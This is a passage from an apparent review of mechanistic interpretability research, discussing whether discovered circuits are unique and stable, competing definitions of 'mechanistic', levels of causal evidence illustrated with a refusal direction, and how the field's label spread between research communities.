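They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. An interpretation divides a neuron's activations into those that stand for 0 and those that stand for 1, and the result has to agree with the interpretation of the neurons feeding into it. A neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.9 when one of them is 1, and 2.0 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the dividing line falls between 0.1 and 0.9, and AND if it falls between 0.9 and 2.0. Later neurons can rule out some of these interpretations, but the 85 circuits still had 45,543 consistent interpretations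 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. They counted 56 formulas of limited depth and tested two algorithms with the swapping test from causal abstraction. They found 159 alignments that passed on every swap, including some for each algorithm.

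More training runs gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment. The circuit counts are too low, because in these runs the researchers skipped subgraphs that kept more than 70 per cent of the network. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that classifies handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 perfect circuits.

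Some of these numbers make the disagreement look larger than it is. A circuit only had to produce perfect output, so a subgraph with a useless extra neuron would count as a separate circuit. The researchers also did not apply Wang's completeness test, which would have rejected a circuit that left out a working duplicate. But they report that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation, and extra neurons can't explain why two different algorithms both passed a swapping test perfectly in the same network.

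### "The circuit for" a task

Researchers routinely write about "the induction circuit" or "the circuit for" indirect objects, which implies that there is only one. Méloux and colleagues found that even in a network of six hidden neurons, more than one circuit can qualify as "the circuit for" a task. They accepted that this result might not carry over to language models, which are very different from such networks.

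Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found that it does carry over to GPT-2, on the task Wang and colleagues studied. They used training to select connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The first two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and chose the right name every time, but shared only 96. After 20 searches with the penalty, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, when the searches differed only in their random starting points, 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

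The evidence is mixed on whether a small common core is the real mechanism. Those 11 connections alone gave the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and three of them did so 86.7 per cent of the time. But removing any one of the three from the full model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also found sparse, accurate circuits that used none of the three, but only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

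These results are strong evidence that a search for a sparse, accurate subgraph of GPT-2 has many solutions, but weaker evidence that the model contains many independent mechanisms. When the researchers deleted the first circuit from the model, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained, yet accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance. If each circuit could stand in for the other, accuracy would not have fallen so far. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

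The test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to score one name above another. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this requirement with a stricter one, that the circuit reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Under the stricter requirement, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 6 per cent under the lenient one. They argue that the extra overlap comes from connections that serve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. They may be right, but the result also means that the number of rival circuits depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to reproduce.

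### Circuits that change with the examples

Automatic methods find a circuit by scoring connections on a set of example prompts, so a different set may give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of ten connections each that share eight have an index of 8/12, or 0.67.

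| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Inputs on which the circuit and the model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new set of examples | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72 per cent of their connections, and 0.799 means they share about 89 per cent. Paraphrasing therefore changed the circuits noticeably, but much less than redrawing the examples did. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one task. Changing the settings of the discovery method could have a much larger effect. On one task in Llama, two such changes produced a circuit whose index with the original was only 0.086.

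Part of the variation is in the network itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small exactly and found that it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The fast approximations that most methods use made the relative variation larger. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a better approximation makes circuits at least as stable, and often more stable, when researchers redraw the examples. It also finds that differently worded templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so averaging over templates may mix several circuits.

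Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. A circuit may change with the examples because the sample was too small, which more data could fix. But if several circuits are equally good by the criteria in use, no amount of data would help researchers choose between them. Many of the circuits in this study were also poor, as the last column of the table shows, and would have failed a faithfulness test anyway. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets, a threshold that the average circuit in their study falls well below.

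Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee instead of a measurement. They run an existing discovery method many times, each time deleting every example with a fixed probability *p*. A component joins the circuit if more than a proportion τ of the runs select it, and stays out if more than τ of them reject it. Otherwise, the method declines to decide, and the component is left out of the final circuit. With high statistical confidence, the decisions that it does make hold for any dataset that differs from the original by up to *r* added, removed or replaced examples, where *r* is the largest whole number for which

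*pʳ* ≥ 1.5 − τ

Suppose *p* is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, and someone changes five examples. A run deletes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and its result is then the same as before the change. The change can therefore affect at most 41 per cent of runs. If more than 95 per cent of runs selected a component before the change, more than 54 per cent will still select it, so the majority can't change. This guarantee holds for up to five changed examples, but not for six.

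On images unlike those used to find the circuits, the certified circuits' accuracy was also up to 56 per cent higher than that of ordinary circuits, and they had up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections and were at least as accurate as ordinary ones. These are best cases, but they suggest that many of the discarded components reflected quirks of the examples. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, not changes to the ablation or discovery method. Certification would also preserve the mistakes of a consistently biased method.

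### Whether the word still means anything

These findings support an argument that calling a subgraph a "circuit" no longer tells us much about the network. A circuit is meant to be the mechanism the network itself uses for a task. If several incompatible circuits pass the same tests, they can't all be that mechanism, so passing the tests doesn't show that a subgraph is the mechanism.

The argument works against anyone who presents a subgraph as *the* mechanism based on a faithfulness score, but it is weaker against those who define "circuit" more modestly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task, so a task can have many circuits without contradiction. Two subgraphs with few connections in common are also not necessarily incompatible,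 because each could capture part of one larger mechanism.

Some researchers would keep the ambitious meaning and make the tests stricter. In the imaginary model with two identical circuits, the completeness test already rejects each circuit alone and accepts the pair. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns similar requirements into statistical tests. The circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other, the rest of the network should retain no information about the task once the circuit is removed, and every connection in the circuit should be necessary. But a strict enough standard may leave very few circuits. Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits already fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. If a model spreads a task over much of its network, the only complete circuit may be too large to explain anything.

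Other researchers look for a unique algorithm and accept that the connections implementing it will vary. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. A model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again. It should then produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixed set, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed between bands, and rarer words gave larger ones. But connections found with one band also helped on the others, and in the four larger models a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the task. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow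 one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

Such a core seems to conflict with Chen's result, where 20 circuits had almost nothing in common, but the two studies used very different procedures. Chen and colleagues set connections outside the circuit to zero, required only that the circuit choose correctly between two names, and in some runs penalised overlap between circuits. Makou and colleagues substituted values from similar inputs and compared the circuit's whole output with the model's. The choices that change a faithfulness score probably also change how many circuits there seem to be.

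The algorithm-level reply works well for copying, and Hu and colleagues cite other cases in which an algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components carrying it out changed. They recommend looking for whatever stays the same across conditions and treating that as the explanation. But this will not always yield one algorithm per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, and each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. A single task name may therefore cover several mechanisms. In the XOR network, the tests failed to determine the algorithm, among other things.

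The third reply is that a circuit can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues cite classical mechanics as a precedent for accepting rival explanations, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Wang's circuit led to the prediction that a second mention of Mary would confuse GPT-2, which would have been just as useful if other circuits had passed the same tests. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers state which explanations they can't distinguish using the evidence, and make claims about that whole group rather than one favoured member.

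How far this reply holds depends on how the circuit will be used. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability by ablating a circuit needs to know that the model has no other route to that ability and that the ablation will not damage much else. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, were consistent across examples of a task, but ablating them harmed other tasks as much as their own. Ablating circuits made of neurons harmed mainly their own task, but these circuits shared few neurons from one example to the next. All of these circuits had passed tests of necessity. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* searched every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language model and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when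 it was high.

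## Mechanistic as a description of a method

Whether a circuit is the mechanism for a task depends partly on what "mechanism" means. Technical definitions of "mechanistic interpretability" range from including any study of a network's internals to requiring a complete causal account of how an input leads to an output, so the same experiment can be mechanistic under one definition but not another.

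### An alternative to saliency maps

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the "Circuits" series. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), saliency maps were then the dominant way to interpret image classifiers, but researchers increasingly doubted them.

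A simple saliency map can be misleading because it shows only how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Suppose the score for "cat" is 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightness of two pixels. When both are 1, the score is 1, and a slight change to either leaves it at 1. The map therefore marks neither pixel as important, although setting both to zero would lower the score to 0. In experiments that Joshi and colleagues cite, saliency maps stayed much the same even when researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, so these maps can't reveal much about what the network had learned.

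In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah recalled a longtime colleague saying that all interpretability research was obviously "bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off, according to a later post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote. Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to take a second look. Olah's team at OpenAI wanted to understand how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

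Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in 2021, as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers". A year later, Olah extended their comparison with a compiled program in an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In his analogy, the weights correspond to the compiled program, the activations to its memory, and neurons or directions to its variables. A weight, like the line of code y = x + 5, means little to someone who doesn't know what the variables stand for.

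Olah made clear in his talk that the comparison is imperfect. Programmers write source code and then compile it, but training produces weights directly from a goal. A network therefore has no original source code to recover, and researchers have to write something like it for the first time.

The note also distinguishes reverse engineering from drawing a saliency map. The number of possible photographs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can test a network on all of them. A saliency map avoids this problem by describing what the network does near a single photograph. Reverse engineering instead studies the weights, which are a finite description of what the network does with every possible photograph.

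By this standard, some later work is closer to saliency maps than its name suggests. An attribution graph, for instance, covers only one prompt. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that researchers who call their work mechanistic have returned to gradients, the rates of change that saliency maps use.

### The narrow and broad senses

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical senses of the term and two cultural senses, which concern communities of researchers. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. These mechanisms must explain at least part of how the network gets from input to output in terms of its intermediate representations. This rules out studies that only compare prompts with answers, and studies that only describe the shape of the activations or what they correlate with.

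In the broad technical sense, any research that describes a model's internals is mechanistic, whether it studies weights or activations and whether or not it tests causes.

The 2021 definition made the broad sense easy to adopt because it stated a goal without specifying acceptable methods. The organisers of a 2024 workshop described the field as reverse engineering a network's algorithms, "often by examining the weights and activations". Research that only examines activations can easily seem to fit this description. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the broader use may have been inevitable, since nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first inspecting its parts. They also observe that current work called mechanistic rarely mentions causality.

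Some researchers want a stricter definition than the narrow one, requiring a complete causal path from the model's input, through its internal representations, to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the difference with induction heads, which help a model continue "ABABA" with "B". A study of these heads is mechanistic in the narrow sense because it explains part of the process. The stricter definition would also require explaining how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict "B" again.

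They conclude that the stricter definition excludes induction heads and most other early work, and that few researchers have adopted it. Excluding induction heads seems right for large models, where researchers identify them by their behaviour. It is less clearly right for the two-layer models Elhage and colleagues studied, because those models' QK and OV tables run all the way from input tokens to output scores. So whether an explanation is complete can depend on the model as well as the method.

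### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

Philosophers of science often describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. The heart, a standard example, has parts such as chambers, valves and muscle, and activities such as contracting, opening and closing. The organisation matters because the same valves in the wrong places would not keep blood moving in one direction.

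The philosophers' sense of mechanism is more demanding than the idea behind Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow sense. They take a causal mechanism to be a function that turns the values of some variables into the values of others. A rule that gives the blood flow for each heart rate would qualify, provided that changing the rate causes the flow to change. It would not be a mechanism in the philosophers' sense, because it leaves out the parts and their arrangement.

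*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on this philosophical tradition to define the field by the explanations it produces. Under this definition, an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the neural network itself, which takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes software to choose tokens, and may run searches or call other models. Someone who explains a chatbot's answer by reading its written reasoning is explaining the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers could also look for causal mechanisms in whole systems, and regard the restriction to models as an accident of the field's history.

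An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that really exist. Saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed it names a cause, but the explanation is not ontic because there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's machine learning example of a non-ontic explanation is a study that explains a change during training by the "efficiency" of different circuits, a quantity its authors hypothesised. Such explanations may still help make predictions.

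The condition is hard to apply to features. A network's weights and activations exist, but a "deception" feature might be only a convenient summary of them. In the preprint of their paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions have the effects it implies, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were not at least roughly true. The small XOR network from the previous section complicates this argument, because two different algorithms passed a swapping test there perfectly. Their success was no coincidence, but it did not show which algorithm the network was really using.

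A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod. One could also explain the expansion by citing the law that metals expand when heated, but that leaves out the steps from cause to effect. A correlation leaves them out too. Ice cream sales rise on days with more shark attacks, probably because hot weather sends people to the beach.

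An explanation is *falsifiable*, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. For example, if a second mention of Mary had not disrupted GPT-2's prediction, that would have been evidence against Wang and colleagues' account of their circuit. The claim that an attention head "helps with language" is hard to falsify because it is compatible with almost any result.

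Faithfulness in Wang and colleagues' sense concerns only the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to correctly predict the activations at each intermediate layer, so one that reaches the correct output by different steps from the model's would fail.

The four conditions do not guarantee a good explanation. A complete record of every multiplication the network performs on a prompt arguably meets all of them, because it is about the model, refers only to real quantities, has no gaps, and would be wrong if a single number were wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such records are usually neither concise nor illuminating, and they think a good explanation must also compress what it explains into something a person can understand.

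### Six kinds of result

The definitions give different verdicts on common kinds of interpretability result:

| Result | Broad sense | Narrow sense | Complete path | Four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Linear probe | Yes | No | No | No |
| List of latents | Yes | No | No | No |
| Steering vector | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| Causally tested circuit | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Disputed |
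| Model that describes activations | Yes | Only with further tests | No | No |

**Saliency maps** are better classed as not mechanistic, even in the broad sense, because Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude them. Calculating a saliency map involves working backwards through all the network's layers, so one could argue that the method examines the internals. But the finished map describes only the input, and a researcher can read it without learning anything about what happens between the input and the output.

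A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a review is positive, from a model's activations. If it is right 92 per cent of the time, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that models can encode grammatical properties they don't need for the task they learned. Joshi and colleagues describe experiments in which probes learned to predict randomly assigned labels, so a high score can partly reflect what the probe has memorised.

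A list of a sparse autoencoder's latents is not by itself mechanistic in the narrow sense, because it only describes the activations. The work does become mechanistic in that sense if researchers go on to test the latents. For example, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latent for the word "short", which gave them causal evidence about one step in the model's spelling.

**Steering vectors.** Steering intervenes on a model's internals and shows that a direction affects the output. If a mechanism is any function from causes to effects, this is enough to count as mechanistic in the narrow sense. If a mechanism needs organised parts, steering is not enough, because an experiment can succeed without revealing what normally sets the direction's value or what later layers do with it. Joshi and colleagues take the second view and call a steering vector a "control handle".

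A steering vector may not represent what its name suggests. Suppose researchers build an "honesty" vector from honest and dishonest passages, and the honest ones are also more formal. The vector might then represent formality. To find out, they would need examples in which honesty and formality vary independently.

**Causally tested circuits.** Wang and colleagues' circuit is a clear case of mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense, because they intervened on attention heads and worked out what many of them do. But they left the MLPs running without explaining them, and they did not know what determines where some of the heads attend. Strictly, the circuit therefore fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation have no gaps. Most published circuits would probably fail it too, which is a problem because Ayonrinde and Jaburi present their definition as a description of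 what active researchers do. Their example of a successful explanation comes from a modular addition network, which is far simpler than a language model.

**Models that describe activations.** Researchers can train a model to answer questions about another model's activations. Given an activation from the middle of a prompt, it might write "the user is asking how to pick a lock". This method studies internals, so it is mechanistic in the broad sense. But the description resembles a probe's output, with sentences in place of labels. The model being studied may not use the information, or the describing model may have inferred it from other clues in the activation.

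Joshi and colleagues similarly conclude that the descriptions language models write for latents can establish a correlation but not a causal role. Researchers could test for a causal role by editing the activation until the description no longer mentions lock-picking, then checking whether the first model's answer changes. If it did, the causal evidence would come from the edit, not the description. The explanation would still lack steps, and the second model is also a neural network that nobody fully understands.

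### What three kinds of evidence show about refusal

Most of these verdicts depend on the experiment behind a result. Joshi and colleagues sort experiments using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between evidence of association, evidence from intervention and evidence for counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each level requires stronger evidence than the one before, and Joshi and colleagues illustrate all three with a model that refuses some requests.

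Suppose researchers give the model 200 prompts, and it refuses 100 of them. They measure how far each prompt's activation lies along a certain direction. The reading is high on 100 prompts, of which the model refuses 90, and low on the other 100, of which it refuses 10. The probability of refusal is 0.5 overall but 0.9 when the reading is high:

P(refusal | reading is high) = 0.9

This association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes the decision. An earlier layer might detect dangerous words, raise the reading, and cause the refusal by another route.

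To test this, the researchers intervene. They set the reading to a high value on all 200 prompts, leave the rest of the calculation to run as usual, and find that the model now refuses 160:

P(refusal | do(reading := high)) = 0.8

"Do" marks a value that the researchers set rather than observed. If the reading had been only a by-product of dangerous words, refusals would have stayed at 100. The researchers can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't call it *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model might have the same effect. They also can't assume that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

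An average also doesn't show how the response to each prompt changed. Refusals would rise from 100 to 160 if 60 prompts switched from compliance to refusal, or if 70 switched to refusal and 10 switched to compliance. A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded. The answer supports a claim about that run only. To extend it to other prompts, researchers need a causal model of how the relevant variables affect one another.

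Joshi and colleagues classify most experiments in which a researcher runs the same prompt with and without a change as interventions rather than counterfactuals, because a counterfactual claim also requires knowing which other factors to hold fixed. Counterfactuals still look easier to establish for a network than for a person, since a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

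Their distinction is most useful for claims about concepts. Overwriting one activation shows what the network does with those particular numbers. If the network had recognised the request as dangerous, many other activations would probably have differed too, so the experiment doesn't show what the network would have done in that case. The distinction seems less important for claims about the numbers themselves. Joshi and colleagues treat it as an open question when activation patching gives the same answer as counterfactual reasoning.

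### Naming the quantity and the intervention

Joshi and colleagues propose that authors name the exact quantity they are estimating, which statisticians call the estimand, and the kind of intervention they used. In the refusal example, the authors would write that setting the reading high at this layer raised refusals from 50 to 80 per cent on these 200 prompts, rather than that they had found "the refusal direction". Readers could then see that the authors had not tested other prompts or looked for other routes to refusal.

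Joshi and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 examine 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often the wording went further than the evidence. In 99 of the 185 claims it could score (54 per cent), the wording could suggest stronger evidence than the method provides. Typically, researchers had intervened on a model and then wrote that a part of it "encodes" something or that they had found "the circuit". The proportion was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

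This does not mean that half the claims are wrong, because an author who writes "encodes" may mean only that a probe can read the information. The proportion fell to 47 per cent when the researchers treated some expressions of this kind as harmless conventions. The study also scored hedged claims as if they were not hedged, and seven language models, including Opus, agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study is decent evidence that the field uses words loosely, but the exact percentage means little.

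### From a location to a mechanism

An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers too often treat whatever their method has located, such as a neuron, a latent or a circuit, as the mechanism itself. They want researchers to establish that the network uses the information in that part, what the part does with it, and how the part works with others. They compare this with neuroscience, where researchers found cells that responded to faces long before they could explain how the brain recognises them.

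The refusal direction shows why a causal effect is not enough to establish what a direction represents. Increasing it could produce more refusals whether it represents the judgement that a request is harmful, the decision to refuse, or merely an apologetic tone that tends to lead into a refusal. To tell these apart, researchers need predictions that differ among the three. If the direction represents harmfulness, for example, increasing it should also change how the model answers when asked whether a request is harmful. If it represents only tone, increasing it should also make harmless answers more apologetic.

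Hu and colleagues add a warning from research on zebra finches, whose singing is disrupted at once when researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region. When researchers destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. The effect of silencing the region was misleading because it also disturbed other regions that receive signals from it. In language models, ablating a head can instead hide its contribution, since backup heads may compensate. Both results depend partly on how the rest of the system responds to the change.

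Researchers can know what each part of a system does without knowing how the parts are organised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, an area in each half of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each side might have maintained this activity alone, or the two might have depended on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Only the two results together showed that either side could maintain the activity and that an undisturbed side could restore the other.

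The same approach could show whether two attention heads can substitute for each other or work in sequence. Hu and colleagues' standard is close to the philosophers' notion of a mechanism and much stricter than the narrow technical sense, which a single causal link can satisfy. They don't expect one study to answer every question, and they let researchers answer the questions in any order.

### Whether success on a task is enough

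Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, who led the first reverse engineering of modular addition, think this effort is often unnecessary. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues argued for a more pragmatic approach, which Joshi and colleagues summarise. They argued that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would advance an ultimate goal, such as making models safer, and should judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. On this view, a probe that reliably detects harmful requests is useful whether or not it identifies a mechanism.

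The objection is strong because measures such as reconstruction error and the quality of a latent's description can look good even when a method has found little, as the experiments on random networks showed. A method is less likely to succeed at a practical task by accident. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that methods without a full causal account have worked, and cite research in which chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts from a neural network.

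They reply that success on a task is informative only if it carries over to the situations that matter. They cite probes and steering vectors that became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. A causal account would specify the assumptions behind a method, so researchers could check them before relying on the method.

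A pragmatist could respond by choosing harder tasks that include unfamiliar inputs and rephrased questions. This works well for failures that researchers can anticipate. It works less well for jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, because a probe's performance on known jailbreaks gives limited assurance about new ones. An accurate account of how the model produces refusals might help researchers predict which new jailbreaks would succeed, though mechanistic explanations can also fail on new inputs.

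Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with the pragmatists that the right level of detail depends on what an explanation is for. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more precise one. The pragmatists' argument is about what researchers should aim for, so it doesn't count against any of the definitions. A probe that works perfectly is still not a mechanistic explanation in the narrow sense, but a pragmatist can accept this and use the probe anyway.

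## Whether mechanistic interpretability names a community

Technical definitions don't fully explain how people use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Two papers can apply the same method to the same kind of model, and researchers may still call only one mechanistic. To account for this, Saphra and Wiegreffe add two cultural senses to the technical ones. The narrow cultural sense covers any research a particular community produces, and the broad one covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

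If two people train identical linear probes and only one of them belongs to the mechanistic interpretability community, only that person's probe is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense. Both probes are mechanistic in the broad cultural sense, as is a saliency map.

### How two groups came to study language models

Researchers in natural language processing were looking inside neural networks before the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" existed. From about 2016 they published studies of what recurrent networks had learned about grammar, and later moved on to transformers. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability.

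Olah's team started in computer vision, which dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference. When some of Olah's team turned to language models in 2021, they entered an area NLP researchers had worked on for about five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the circuits approach was a departure from earlier work in vision, but that in language it continued the existing field's goals and methods.

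Many people who joined this work came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often worried that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some members of the wider AI safety community opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous abilities. Bereska and Gavves remarked in 2024 that the most accessible introductions to the field were scattered across blogs and lists.

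Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know that the second group existed. The newcomers often learned the subject from tutorials whose history of language-model research began in 2021 or 2022. When the newcomers started publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering old results. One NLP researcher, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents.

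The label spread anyway. Prospective students were excited about mechanistic interpretability, charities linked to the effective altruism movement gave millions in grants for it, and new workshops used the name. Many NLP researchers began to use the label for their own work to signal that they were taking part in the same discussion. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the label then stopped distinguishing the two groups and acquired its broad cultural sense.

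Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), however, write in *Unboxing the Black Box* that academia has not broadly adopted the term "mechanistic interpretability". In Web of Science, an index of academic publications, they found only 23 publications from 2024 that matched it, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". But the 23 were up from three in 2022, and the index leaves out blogs and forums. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on the topic at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. The label was probably spreading fast from a small base, which would explain why it seemed everywhere to people at the main AI conferences but rare to people who searched the wider literature.

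### The argument that the label tracks authors

The case for the narrow cultural sense can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

- Both groups use the same methods.
- People call one group's papers mechanistic and withhold the word from the other group's.
- Therefore the word tracks who wrote a paper, not how they did the research.

Saphra and Wiegreffe support the claim about methods by going through the older field's main tools. Each has a later counterpart in work by the mechanistic community, and similar criticisms apply to both:

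| NLP interpretability | Mechanistic counterpart | Shared criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on word vectors | Steering vectors | A pattern in the vectors may not affect what the model does |
| Maps of where a model attends | Attention patterns of heads in circuits | Attention to a word may not explain the output |
| Neurons for sentiment or syntax | Neurons in circuits | One neuron can respond to unrelated things |
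| Probes for grammatical properties | Linear probes and sparse autoencoders | The model may not use the information |

Even some surprising findings recurred. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers reported that probes could seem to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported a similarly surprising result, that latents from random networks could be easily described. Borrowing has also become more open. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said he had become "a big convert to probes".

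Reviewers who sort papers by topic find the same overlap. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about syntax, classes 140 papers as mechanistic. These papers use more than 80 methods, but the two most common approaches are probing and behavioural testing, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs.

The overlap is incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the work on induction heads went further than earlier studies of attention, because it explained how pairs of heads work together, and that the mechanistic community tests its readings of attention patterns causally more often than NLP researchers do. NLP researchers make more use of linguistics and of automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, while the mechanistic community has concentrated on circuits and how they form during training. The premise is largely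 true of individual tools, but the two groups have tended to use them on different questions.

### The guide that left out the ROME paper

The best evidence that people withheld the label comes from a guide that Nanda published in 2022, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited the technique to the ROME paper, by Kevin Meng and colleagues. ROME is a method for locating where a language model stores a fact and then editing the weights to change it. Yet the guide classed the ROME paper itself as non-mechanistic, although it used activation patching. (The credit was also misplaced, since Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.)

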